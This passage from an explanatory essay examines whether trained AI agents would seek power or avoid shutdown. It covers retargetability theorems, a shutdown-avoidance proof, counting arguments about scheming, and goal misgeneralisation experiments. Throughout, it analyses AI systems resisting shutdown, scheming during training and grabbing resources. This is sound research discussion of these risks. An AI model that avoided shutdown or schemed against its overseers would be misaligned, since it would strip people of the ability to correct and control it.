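By contrast, the basic version of DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so it never picked up even the first key. Because it never received a reward for any item, its training would have gone the same way whatever the items were worth, and swapping their values cannot get it out of the room.

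Now take a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. Assume that the items have different positive values and that training finds the most valuable collection within reach. If the trained policy stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values makes the sword worth more, so training now produces a policy that leaves to get it. This algorithm is simply retargetable out of the first room. (If the agent can finish with both a sword and a key, it does better by leaving whatever the values are, which only helps the argument.)

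The items' values have to be positive and different. If every item is worth nothing, shuffling the values has no effect, and an agent with no reward to learn from will tend to stay where it started.

Turner and Tadepalli didn't train any agents for this analysis. They inferred DQN's behaviour from its published score, and they say that Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, is probably highly retargetable. Go-Explore is good at finding new places and remembering how to return to them. Based on such cases, they suggest that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because these algorithms explore more possibilities and can therefore respond to a wider range of rewards.

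If this is right, a weak agent's good behaviour is not very reassuring. An agent that can't find its way out of a room won't seek power outside it, whatever its reward function. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli gave the same explanation for why training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous. They thought agents at the time couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

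Turner has pointed out that researchers can test for retargetability in simulated environments by training with many different reward functions and comparing the results. In the video game Minecraft, for example, they could reward agents for reaching different parts of a huge map, most of which is far from the starting point. Agents from a weak training process would wander around near the start whatever the reward. With a stronger process, most agents would begin by getting fast transport, such as a horse, even though their destinations differed. This test doesn't require looking inside the networks, but it also wouldn't show whether the agents had goals.

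### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

The random rule in the table picks an ending at random and then brings it about, which is very different from taking random actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

If Pac-Man moves at random, he soon runs into a ghost. Suppose he has to pass ten junctions to reach the later parts of the game, and only one of the four exits at each junction is safe. Moving at random, he gets through about once in a million attempts. If he picks one of the game's many endings at random and knows how to reach it, he almost always gets through, because nearly all of the endings lie beyond the junctions. Turner describes this as the other side of instrumental convergence. If most goals require the same few preparatory steps, an agent is unlikely to take those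 steps by accident.

So a retargetable agent tends to survive only if something connects outcomes to the actions that lead to them. A planner makes this connection by searching while it runs, but training can also build it into a policy made up of heuristics beforehand, through trial and error.

The same counting argument can also give opposite predictions depending on whether designers reward actions or outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first move is to climb down the ladder. If designers reward the first move itself, most reward functions train the agent to make a fatal move, because four of the five possible moves are fatal. If they reward where the agent ends up, most reward functions train it to climb down, because it must do so to reach nearly all the possible situations. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over single actions less worrying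 than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

### When changing the reward makes no difference

Even a simple outcome can be too hard for training to find. Turner describes an environment where a learner can get candy, chocolate or a hug. If there are three actions, one for each result, a learner with 100 trials will almost certainly find the one that earns the most. But if there are a trillion actions and only two lead to chocolate, the learner will almost certainly never find it, so rewarding chocolate won't change where the learner goes. The three results are symmetrical in value, but training isn't equally likely to find each of them.

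Similarly, a planner with limited knowledge can choose only among the outcomes it knows how to bring about, so the count must include only those outcomes. If the planner knows many ways to use power and few ways to do without it, the argument still works.

Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations, so it has no reward function to change. Turner notes that it is not retargetable by a utility function and that it is biased towards whatever the demonstrators did, which is usually not an extreme grab for power. The definition allows other kinds of setting, so one could treat the set of demonstrations as the setting, since different demonstrations would train different behaviour. But the theorem would predict power-seeking only if the shuffled sets of demonstrations led to it more often than not, and there is no obvious reason why they should. Turner and Tadepalli analysed only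 planning and reinforcement learning, and left open whether their result applies to other kinds of machine learning.

They also didn't see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which arguably best describe the real world. Three years later, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* still found no satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal.

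### Where goals come back in

Training can reinforce only behavior that occurs during training. Rewards outside the first room made no difference to DQN because it never left that room. Similarly, if no agent takes control of resources from people during training, rewarding the results can't directly teach agents to do so. Yet taking control of resources from people is the kind of power-seeking that worries Turner and Tadepalli.

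They try to bridge this gap with what they call speculation. They suggest that a highly capable trained agent may be "optimizing internally represented goals over its model of the environment". They also think that different reward functions would train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, changing the reward could redirect the agent even towards outcomes it never reached in training, because it could work out how to reach them. They rely on this speculation to predict that advanced reinforcement learning will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

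An internal goal, combined with a model of the world, can thus lead an agent to useful actions, as exploration did in Montezuma's Revenge. Heuristics are enough for the office robot to dock at noon, since most reward functions would reinforce docking. But no change of reward could have taught the robot to unplug the router as a habit, because this never happened in training. A robot that planned towards its objective might still unplug the router, whether the objective concerned parcels, cups or plants.

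Heuristics can also carry over to new situations, sometimes in ways that happen to keep a system running. But the theorem predicts this only if changing the reward changes where the heuristics lead in those situations, and does so regularly enough for the counting argument to work. Agents that learned different goals and planned towards them would respond to reward in roughly this way, but it is much less clear why agents that rely on heuristics would.

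Turner has since said that this work, unlike the earlier paper on optimal policies, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. But he thinks it is informative about decision-makers that care about things, meaning that they choose based on, for example, how many diamonds a decision leads to. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses retargetability to predict how trained agents behave in new situations, and explicitly assumes that the agent has learned a goal.

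## Is a learned goal needed to predict behaviour in new situations?

The retargetability theorem covers only outcomes that training can reach, so we can't use it to predict what a trained robot would do in a building it has never seen. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár of DeepMind addressed this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They call a tendency "probable" if it is likely to arise in trained agents, and "predictive" if it lets us foresee undesirable behaviour in new situations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, most of the goals a trained agent could have learned would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

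### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramár accept two objections to applying the earlier theorems to trained agents. An agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. They therefore assume that the agent learns some internally represented goal, in Ngo and colleagues' sense of the term. To keep the mathematics simple, they treat this as learning a reward function, which may differ from the training reward.

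Krakovna and Kramár define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state it visited during training. In CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the end of the level in training, the set contains reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end. It also contains much stranger ones, because the definition puts no limit on the rewards for unvisited states.

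The proof relies on this freedom. Suppose someone carries the office delivery robot to a building it has never seen. A reward function that fits the robot's behaviour in the old office will still fit after we shuffle the values it assigns to places in the new building, because those values did not affect the training rewards. This is clearest if the robot could not have reached the new building by itself. If it could have, a goal that placed a huge reward there would have given it a reason to abandon its parcels, so its behaviour in training would not fit that goal.

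### Trading shutdown for a place to stay

In the new situation, one action is certain to shut the agent down and the others are not. The agent enters the shutdown state only once, so it collects the reward for being there only once. It may be able to return to other states again and again. Krakovna and Kramár call these recurrent states, and they measure how much the repetition is worth by the expected discounted visit count:

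V = P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …

Here P₁ is the probability that the agent is in the state one step from now, P₂ is the probability that it is there two steps from now, and so on, if it follows a policy that reaches the state and keeps coming back. If the robot can step straight into the lobby and stay there, V is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

If the robot's goal gives shutdown a reward of 50 and each step in the lobby a reward of 2, staying in the lobby permanently is worth 2 × 10 = 20, so the robot prefers to shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying in the lobby is worth 50 × 10 = 500 and shutdown only 2, so the robot stays on.

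The same thing happens with any numbers, provided that V is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least V times the lobby's, so it is the larger of the two. After the swap, the robot can collect the larger reward repeatedly in the lobby or the smaller one once by shutting down. (The exception is a goal that gives every state in the new building a reward of zero, in which case the swap changes nothing.)

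If n recurrent states have a V greater than 1, there are n such swaps. Each produces a different goal, because shutdown originally had a higher reward than any of the n states, and each swap moves that reward to a different state. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n don't. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside.

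The number n depends on γ, the weight the agent gives to the future. Suppose the robot needs 30 steps to reach a storeroom where it could stay forever. When γ is 0.9, the storeroom's V is about 0.47, so it doesn't count towards n. When γ is 0.99, V is about 75, so it does. As γ approaches 1, n rises until it includes every recurrent state the agent can reach.

### Six assumptions and a seventh

Krakovna and Kramár list six simplifying assumptions:

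1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible goal set.
3. There are finitely many states and actions.
4. No state has a negative reward.
5. The discount factor γ is high.
6. The new situation is very different from training, in that the agent can't get from it to any state that it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards excludes agents that are penalised for continuing to run. Suppose the robot's goal gives a single reward of −1 for shutting down and −2 for each step in the lobby. When γ is 0.9, staying in the lobby gives a total of −20, so shutting down is better. After the swap, staying gives −10 and shutting down gives −2. Shutting down is still better, so the proof fails when negative rewards are allowed.

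The last assumption means that the robot can never return to the old office, so nothing it learned to value there can affect its choice. This simplifies the proof but removes most of the influence that training might have had, since all that carries over from the old office is that the robot has a goal.

The definitions also assume that the agent takes the optimal action for its learned goal even in a state it has never visited. The robot has to know, or at least act as if it knew, that it could stay in the lobby and collect a reward at every step. *The Veto Variable* says the result moves the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it". But some of the old idealisation remains, because the agent still has to be optimal for its learned goal, even though it no longer has to be optimal for the training reward.

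### Ten choices with and without a goal

Removing the learned goal shows what it contributes. This example is the author's own, not Krakovna and Kramár's. The new building has nine rooms, and the robot can get from any room to any other. In each room it can do five things: stay put, go through one of three doors, or drive onto a plate that switches it off for good. The discount factor is high enough for all nine rooms to count, so n is 9.

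First suppose that the robot has a goal drawn at random from the compatible set. It avoids the plate at its first choice with probability at least 9/10. The probability that it is still running after ten choices is also at least 9/10, because its later choices follow from the same goal. If a step in some room is worth delaying shutdown for, so is each further step there, so a robot that has a reason to avoid the plate now will still have one later.

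Now suppose that the robot has no goal, and that nothing it learned in the old office affects what it does in the new one. At every step it picks one of the five actions at random, independently of its earlier choices. Its chance of surviving the first choice is 4/5, which is not much worse than that of the robot with a goal. But its chance of surviving ten choices is only (4/5)¹⁰, or about 0.11.

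This robot is unrealistically erratic. A trained network might instead have an arbitrary but fixed response to each room. It would have a better than even chance of never switching itself off, because in each new room it is as likely to stay put forever as to drive onto the plate, and it might also end up going round in a circle. But it would stay on only because it got stuck, and it would do nothing to avoid a plate on its route.

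More realistically, the robot's heuristics, such as turning away from a crowd near the kitchen, may carry over to situations that resemble its training. Suppose some plates in the new building are next to crowded kitchen counters and others are in empty corridors. The robot always turns away from the plates near the counters, but it picks at random among its five actions when it meets a plate in a corridor.

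| Robot | Survives one choice | Survives ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drawn at random from the compatible set | At least 0.90 | At least 0.90 |
| Random, unrelated responses | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Heuristics, with all ten plates near crowds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heuristics, with five of the ten plates near crowds | 1.00 near a crowd, 0.80 elsewhere | 0.33 |

If every threat looks like one from training, the robot with heuristics does better than the theorem guarantees for a robot with a goal. Its advantage disappears as the threats become less familiar. Resemblance can also mislead it, so it may drive straight onto a plate that has a green light like the charger's.

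A goal, then, links the robot's choices in different situations. If the robot values being in the lobby, it has a reason to avoid a plate in a corridor, a plate with a green light and a phone app that turns it off, even though all they share is their effect on whether it gets there. A heuristic would protect the robot from a new threat only if that threat looked like an old one.

### Does the goal have to be inside the robot?

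In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that the proof would still work without mentioning internal representations, because it is enough for the agent to behave consistently with some reward function. The reader is right about the proof. Like the earlier theorems, it would apply to a set of heuristics that happened to produce the behaviour a single goal would recommend in all nine rooms.

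But Turner pointed out in the same discussion that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour after the fact. To predict the robot's behaviour, we have to suppose that a reward function already determines all of its choices, including those it has not yet faced. An internally represented goal would explain this, and without one it is hard to see why the robot's responses in nine unfamiliar rooms should all fit the same reward function.

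The prediction in this example also depends on which things we treat as equally likely. If all compatible goals are equally likely, the robot avoids the plate at its first choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 80% if all five actions are equally likely. Someone who reasoned only that the robot will either switch itself off or not might say 50%. We need a reason to count goals, rather than something else, before we can prefer the first figure.

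### The network that should not be able to add

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that this kind of counting is unsound. They criticise an argument, discussed in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, about "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. According to the argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, because behaving well serves that goal, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do equally well. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

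Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. A network that has learned the pattern in its training data must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has overfitted, or merely memorised the data, can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

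They illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every pair, or about 10 to the power of 430,100,828. The training data contained only 992 problems, and about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 of these assignments fit it perfectly. The share of those that also give the right answer to more than half of the other problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on these problems generalise to new ones.

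Networks that generalise badly are also fairly easy to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks classified their training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. They were often close, in the space of possible network settings, to the network that ordinary training finds, which scored 98.5%. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions, but Belrose and Pope note that wider networks usually generalise better.

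So training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, by which we assign every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, the principle gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6. But if we apply it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, it implies that dice will often end up balanced on a corner.

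*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a straight line drawn at random between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. Similarly, we can't say how likely a "random" goal is to favour shutdown unless we know something about how training produces goals.

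One way to rescue the principle is to apply it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome, as the philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested. If a network contained a general ability to achieve goals and a separate slot that held its current goal, the contents of the slot would explain its behaviour. It might then be reasonable to treat all goals, but not all behaviours, as equally likely. This would justify using the 90% figure for the robot rather than the 80% one. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view. They also doubt that networks have such slots, because training a network for its task as a whole is usually more efficient. They think behaviour comes first and goals are a way of describing it.

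The shutdown theorem's assumption of a random draw depends on the assumption of a learned goal, because we have a reason to count goals rather than responses only if the agent represents a goal internally.

### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith agreed that the principle of indifference has serious problems but thought we need something like it. Suppose we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. It seems reasonable to give each of them a low probability of being the murderer, although nobody picked the murderer by lottery.

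Carlsmith also gave the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing there last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure activities, but that is hardly evidence about where he eats. Carlsmith argued that, similarly, the fact that training doesn't overfit may not be evidence about which goals it produces.

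The example is persuasive, but the two cases may be more alike than golf and restaurants. Both concern how networks extend what they have learned, whether to adding numbers they have not seen or to controlling a robot in rooms it has not seen. Carlsmith allowed that evidence about which networks training favours could quickly outweigh the count, just as learning that Bob loves Mexican food would. He also explicitly assumed that the system has goals, and asked only which ones.

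Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied differently. He argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs rather than patterns of answers, including all the ways of writing each program. Suppose a computer's instructions are an endless string of random ones and zeros. If a program takes up only the first k digits, a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all strings will run it, because the remaining digits can be anything. A short program for addition is therefore far more common than one that has to list millions of arbitrary answers. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

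Hubinger argued that a counting argument could still favour schemers. Suppose it takes *a* binary digits to specify the goal that designers want, and *l* binary digits to specify only that the system has some long-term goal, with the digits that follow determining which one. Any long-term goal will do for a schemer, so every string that begins with those *l* digits counts as a schemer. If *l* were 20 and *a* were 30, schemers would be about 1,000 times as common. Hubinger did not claim to know that *l* is smaller than *a*. He argued that a counting argument can be valid without predicting that networks overfit.

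In the discussion that followed, the defence of the original essay was that Hubinger's method is not really indifferent, because it gives much more weight to short programs, and that there is little reason to think neural networks resemble this imaginary computer. Turner suggested counting settings of the network's parameters instead, since many settings can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but said that nobody understands these settings well enough to count them effectively. Turner has since described his own two papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments".

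John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, thought that a sound version of the argument would start from why networks generalise. He thought they generalise because training favours compact solutions. If a general procedure for searching for ways to achieve a goal is a compact solution to many problems, training might produce it. The argument would then give a reason to think that agents learn goals, instead of assuming it. But Wentworth doubted, with low confidence, that search is a compact solution for current types of network.

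### What survives of the shutdown theorem

Turner had raised a similar objection to the shutdown theorem itself. He considered an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. Almost all reward functions that fit its training would send it somewhere arbitrary in a new maze, because they can place a reward in any unvisited state. But the agent tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there. Turner had predicted this by asking which features of the mazes had regularly accompanied reward in training. He concluded that choosing a goal at random from those compatible with the training is a poor model of what agents learn.

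Krakovna agreed that the set of compatible goals doesn't generally predict what an agent will do in new situations. She argued that we can still predict it will tend to avoid shutdown, since nearly all the goals have that in common. She added that the tendencies Turner described might count as compatible goals in a broader sense, and that an agent pursuing them would probably seek power to some degree. But she called this a vague intuition, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

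The theorem doesn't require every compatible goal to be equally likely. Suppose that training is at most c times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as any one of the n goals we get by swapping rewards. Then the probability that the agent shuts itself down is at most c/(c + n). In the building with nine rooms, this bound is 10% if c is 1, 50% if c is 9 and 90% if c is 81. With 999 rooms, it is below 1% even if c is 9. So a moderate bias in training doesn't matter much if the agent has many places to go.

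However, the bias may be stronger than moderate. In the addition experiment, training was biased strongly enough towards the correct pattern to overcome odds that would take many millions of digits to write out. Drawing at random from the compatible set assumes that the value of each new state is unrelated to anything the agent has learned, just as the erratic robot's actions in each new room were unrelated to its training. Real networks don't generalise like this. If engineers had trained the robot in many different buildings to drive onto the plate whenever someone asked, it might well do so in the next building too, however many rooms that building had.

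But if the robot has learned to value delivering parcels, and still values this in the new building, we don't need to count goals. It can deliver parcels there only while it is running, so it has a reason to avoid the plate. This is Omohundro's and Bostrom's original argument, applied to a particular goal.

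## Could the danger lie in successful plans, whatever the agent is like?

Some writers think we can predict that an AI system will be dangerous without knowing what it values, just by looking at the task people give it. Rob Bensinger made this argument in 2023 in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

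Bensinger's example of a very ambitious aim is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions, including thoughts and written outputs. He considers a plan drawn at random from all those that can be written in some formal language and would achieve the aim, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. He thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

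Bensinger allows that some successful plans are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. First, the aim is so hard that a successful plan usually requires developing enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather as many resources as possible and remove potential threats. Third, people are both resources and potential threats, since our bodies, food, water and air can be used and we might build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself". Zack Davis made a similar claim in a group discussion, calling instrumental convergence "a fact about reality" rather than about AI psychology.

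If the danger lies in successful plans, it may not matter whether a trained network has a goal or consists of heuristics. Confining the AI wouldn't be enough, because a dangerous plan does its damage even if people carry it out themselves. In the online discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger said that one reason to talk about plans is that it makes clear why we can't solve the problem by letting an AI only recommend them.

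Bensinger had called it a misconception that the danger comes from "something murky about 'agents'", but others who worry about AI risk disagreed with this framing. Richard Ngo, replying to an earlier draft, said that agents which try to achieve goals are exactly what he worries about.

### Most goals or most plans

Turner replied to Bensinger and Davis in January 2026, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that they are describing something other than instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what most goals would lead an AI to do. Bensinger claims instead that most plans that would achieve a single hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Turner calls this "success-conditioned convergence".

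The plan most likely to succeed can be dangerous even if nearly all workable plans are harmless, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that for every goal a system might have, a thousand harmless plans each have a 90% chance of success and one dangerous plan has a 99% chance. A system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will be dangerous whatever its goal. If the thousand plans are dangerous and the one with a 99% chance is harmless, the same system will never choose a dangerous plan, even though nearly all the workable plans are dangerous.

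Turner argues that instrumental convergence and success-conditioned convergence both depend on AI psychology, by which he means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. For the first, he relies on his work with Tadepalli on retargetability, which shows that instrumental convergence depends on how a system turns goals into plans. The dependence is less obvious for success-conditioned convergence, which seems to assume only that the AI succeeds.

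### What the world fixes and what it leaves open

Turner imagines that he is in the middle of a long hallway with only a few minutes to act. One-way doors at either end lead to bananas and apples respectively. He can go through either door or stay where he is, but no plan will get him both fruits, whatever he wants and however he thinks. His surroundings determine his options, but to predict which way he will walk, we also need to know something about him.

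The world also fixes how much a system must give up to stay safe. Turner calls this the alignment tax, and measures it by how far the chance of success falls when a system considers only safe plans. He describes three cases:

- **No tax.** Safe plans are easy to find, so any danger comes from the way the system chooses.
- **Total tax.** There is no safe way to succeed, so trying to succeed is dangerous for any system. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever. He notes that Bensinger and Davis do not claim that ambitious technology is like this.
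- **Some tax.** Safe plans exist but are less likely to work, so the outcome depends on how the system trades safety against success.

Suppose that 1,000 plans might lead to brain emulation and that 990 of them are dangerous. The best dangerous plan has a 95% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, so limiting the system to safe plans lowers its best chance of success by 25 percentage points. Whether the system picks a dangerous plan depends on how it chooses.

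| How the system chooses | What it chooses |
|---|---|
| Draws one of the 1,000 plans at random | A dangerous plan, 99% of the time |
| Takes the plan most likely to succeed | The dangerous plan with a 95% chance |
| Rules out dangerous plans, then takes the one most likely to succeed | The safe plan with a 70% chance |
| Considers familiar human plans first and takes the first with at least a 60% chance | Probably a safe plan, if familiar plans are mostly safe |

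Turner thinks that people who believe the danger comes from the task tacitly assume a system that chooses the plan most likely to succeed. One could reply that companies will build such systems because they are more profitable, but this reply still depends on AI psychology because it is about which kinds of AI people will build and deploy.

Bensinger's post does include a premise of this kind. He argues that current methods will produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation. He says we feel safe around plans because most of them are weak or come from human minds, whereas AI systems lack human psychology and won't stay weak. This may be true, but it is a claim about AI systems, and we couldn't learn it by studying the plans.

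### Which plans are likely?

Any claim about what most successful plans are like needs a rule for weighting them. Bensinger weights them by length, and Turner objects that this assumes something about how AI systems choose plans. An AI that is averse to lying, for example, will choose different plans from one that hates people.

Quintin Pope, who later wrote the essay on counting arguments with Belrose, raised a similar objection in 2023. He pointed out that any training process can be described as random sampling with some bias, so the conclusion depends on the bias. Another reader replied that a bias different from ours is enough for danger, since an arbitrary bias is unlikely to favour the same plans as a human mind. Pope answered that people's biases also differ without making us all enemies, and that networks trained on human data learn somewhat human-like biases. By then they were debating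 what trained networks are like, which the argument about plans was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even if we accept Bensinger's weighting, dangerous plans may not dominate. As one commenter noted, a plan that begins by seizing resources may be more robust, so more of its minor variations will work. But the extra steps also make it longer. Suppose seizing resources raises the share of variations that work from 10% to 90%, which makes dangerous plans nine times as common as safe ones. If describing the extra steps takes two more binary digits, weighting by length divides this ratio by four, so dangerous plans are still about twice as likely. If it takes ten more digits, the weighting divides the ratio by 1,024, and safe plans are over 100 times as likely.

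The same commenter suspected that Bensinger was assuming an AI that tries to maximise its chance of success. If the AI instead took the first plan that seemed good enough, we would have to find out empirically which plans it tends to consider first.

Another commenter agreed that most short successful plans are dangerous, but thought this was because they would be something like "run this program, then do what it tells you", where the program creates an extremely powerful AI. He thought this made the argument circular. Bensinger replied that it only adds a step to the explanation, and that the main problem is still that most such plans would kill us. Bensinger is right that the argument isn't strictly circular. But if a plan is dangerous because it creates a powerful AI, we still need to explain why that AI would be dangerous, which again raises the question of what it is like inside.

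Assuming success also raises a difficulty. We can discard the plans that fail on paper, but a machine can do this only if it can tell which plans would work. It can't rely on luck, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 binary digits, and drawing them at random would almost certainly never produce a plan for anything difficult. A machine could search for plans it expects to work, but then it would have to represent the aim internally. Learned heuristics might also produce a successful plan, though training can't directly reinforce success at something no system has yet done.

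### Gas on both sides of a door

The best reply to Turner came from a commenter on his essay, who compared the problem to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. If you close the door, the chance of trapping more than 55% of the particles on one side is less than one in a billion billion, even with only 10,000 particles, because very few of their possible arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but that possibility doesn't make the explanation based on counting arrangements wrong.

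The commenter argued that "most programs that lead to brain emulation also kill humanity" might similarly be a good first explanation of why a real attempt would go badly. Turner would need to do more to refute it than point out that a safer way of choosing programs is possible in principle. The commenter claimed only that Turner's essay leaves open whether the two cases are alike. Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the programs themselves rather than the way we generate them. He added that psychology matters more for some tasks than for others, depending on the alignment tax.

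The commenter is right that a bare possibility proves little. But the explanation works for gas because an ordinary door closes in the same way wherever the particles are, whereas AI developers do pay attention to whether plans are dangerous. They train systems on human writing and penalise harmful answers, so they are in effect trying to build the device that tracks the particles. They may fail, especially on tasks far beyond anything in training. But the network that learned to add shows that training that favours the right pattern can produce it even when it is extremely unlikely by chance.

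### Psychology without goals

Turner shows that we have to assume something about how a system chooses. A system could choose using a bundle of heuristics, which his definition of AI psychology explicitly includes alongside goals and optimisation algorithms. His argument therefore doesn't show that instrumental convergence requires an agent with goals, though his title might suggest it.

Suppose training has rewarded a system for finishing large engineering projects, and it has picked up the habit of starting every project by acquiring as much computing power as it can. Its plans might be dangerous even if it never represents the finished project or compares possible futures. To predict the danger, we would need to know about the habit, so Turner would be right that the prediction depends on psychology, but it wouldn't depend on an internally represented goal.

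One commenter read Turner's notion of psychology as a set of probabilities over policies, meaning how likely each pattern of behaviour is before we observe the system, rather than as an account of decision-making. We could then express the assumption that a system never does anything unsafe by giving every unsafe policy a probability of zero, without describing the computations that keep the system safe. Turner's definition does mention computation, but his argument works just as well on the commenter's reading. Two systems with the same behaviour but different internal workings would then support the same predictions.

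### If developers optimise hard for success

Turner allows that optimising hard for success might by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are unsafe. He calls this weaker claim a valid conjecture but does not argue for or against it.

The conjecture is more plausible than the claim that the danger lies in the task alone, because it includes an assumption about how systems choose. But the number of unsafe plans may matter less than he suggests. Suppose a system considers several randomly drawn plans and keeps the one most likely to succeed. The table shows how often it keeps a dangerous plan in two imaginary worlds.

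| Plans considered | 1% of plans are dangerous, and these always beat safe ones | 99% of plans are dangerous, but safe ones always beat them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | Less than 0.01% |

The harder the system optimises, the less it matters how common dangerous plans are and the more it matters whether being dangerous makes a plan more likely to succeed. Bensinger's second reason, that a plan is more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, is therefore more important to the conjecture than his claim about the vast majority of plans. That reason is also very close to Bostrom's original point about what would help with most goals.

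The words "by default" add the assumption that developers select for success and little else. If developers can recognise dangerous plans and also select against them, those plans no longer have the advantage. Recognising them may be hard when the aim is something nobody has done before, because the people checking a plan may not understand how it works.

This kind of optimisation can be spread across several systems. A company could have a language model write 1,000 plans, use a separate program to predict how likely each is to succeed, and carry out the one that scores highest. Even if the language model were only a bundle of heuristics for writing plausible plans, the company would still be selecting for success, and would choose a dangerous plan if one scored highest.

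## Can heuristics without planning acquire resources or avoid shutdown?

A policy that never compares possible futures can still learn to gather resources or avoid shutdown if doing so regularly led to reward during training. This habit can persist in settings where it no longer helps.

### How training turns a means into a habit

Many reinforcement learning methods pair an actor with a critic, as in the CoinRun agent. After each step they compute how much better things went than the critic expected:

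δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the step, and V(now) and V(next) are the critic's estimates of future reward before and after the step. If δ is positive, training makes the actor more likely to take the same action in similar situations.

Suppose the office robot, early in its training, happens to dock at the charger when its battery is low. The critic has learned that a robot with a low battery usually makes 2 more deliveries that day and a charged one makes 10. Docking delivers no parcel and earns no reward. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, δ is still 0 + 10 − 2 = 8, so training strengthens docking. Once docking is routine, the critic predicts 10 deliveries even when the battery is low, so δ falls to about zero and training stops strengthening the habit.

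The engineers can then delete the critic, since the actor can run the robot without it. The critic's estimates connected charging with delivering parcels, but the actor may have only a tendency to approach the green light when the battery gauge is low. If the engineers later power the robot wirelessly but leave the old gauge running, the robot will still go to the charger at noon, even though charging no longer helps it deliver parcels.

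### The agent that collected too many keys

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ran past the coin, also trained an agent that had to gather a resource. The agent moved through randomly generated mazes of keys and chests, picking up any key it touched. If it touched a chest while holding a key, the chest opened and used up the key. Only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

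In the training mazes every key is useful, so an agent can do very well by looking for keys and visiting chests now and then. In the test mazes half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and it received much less reward than in training. The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right-hand corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these, leaving chests unopened.

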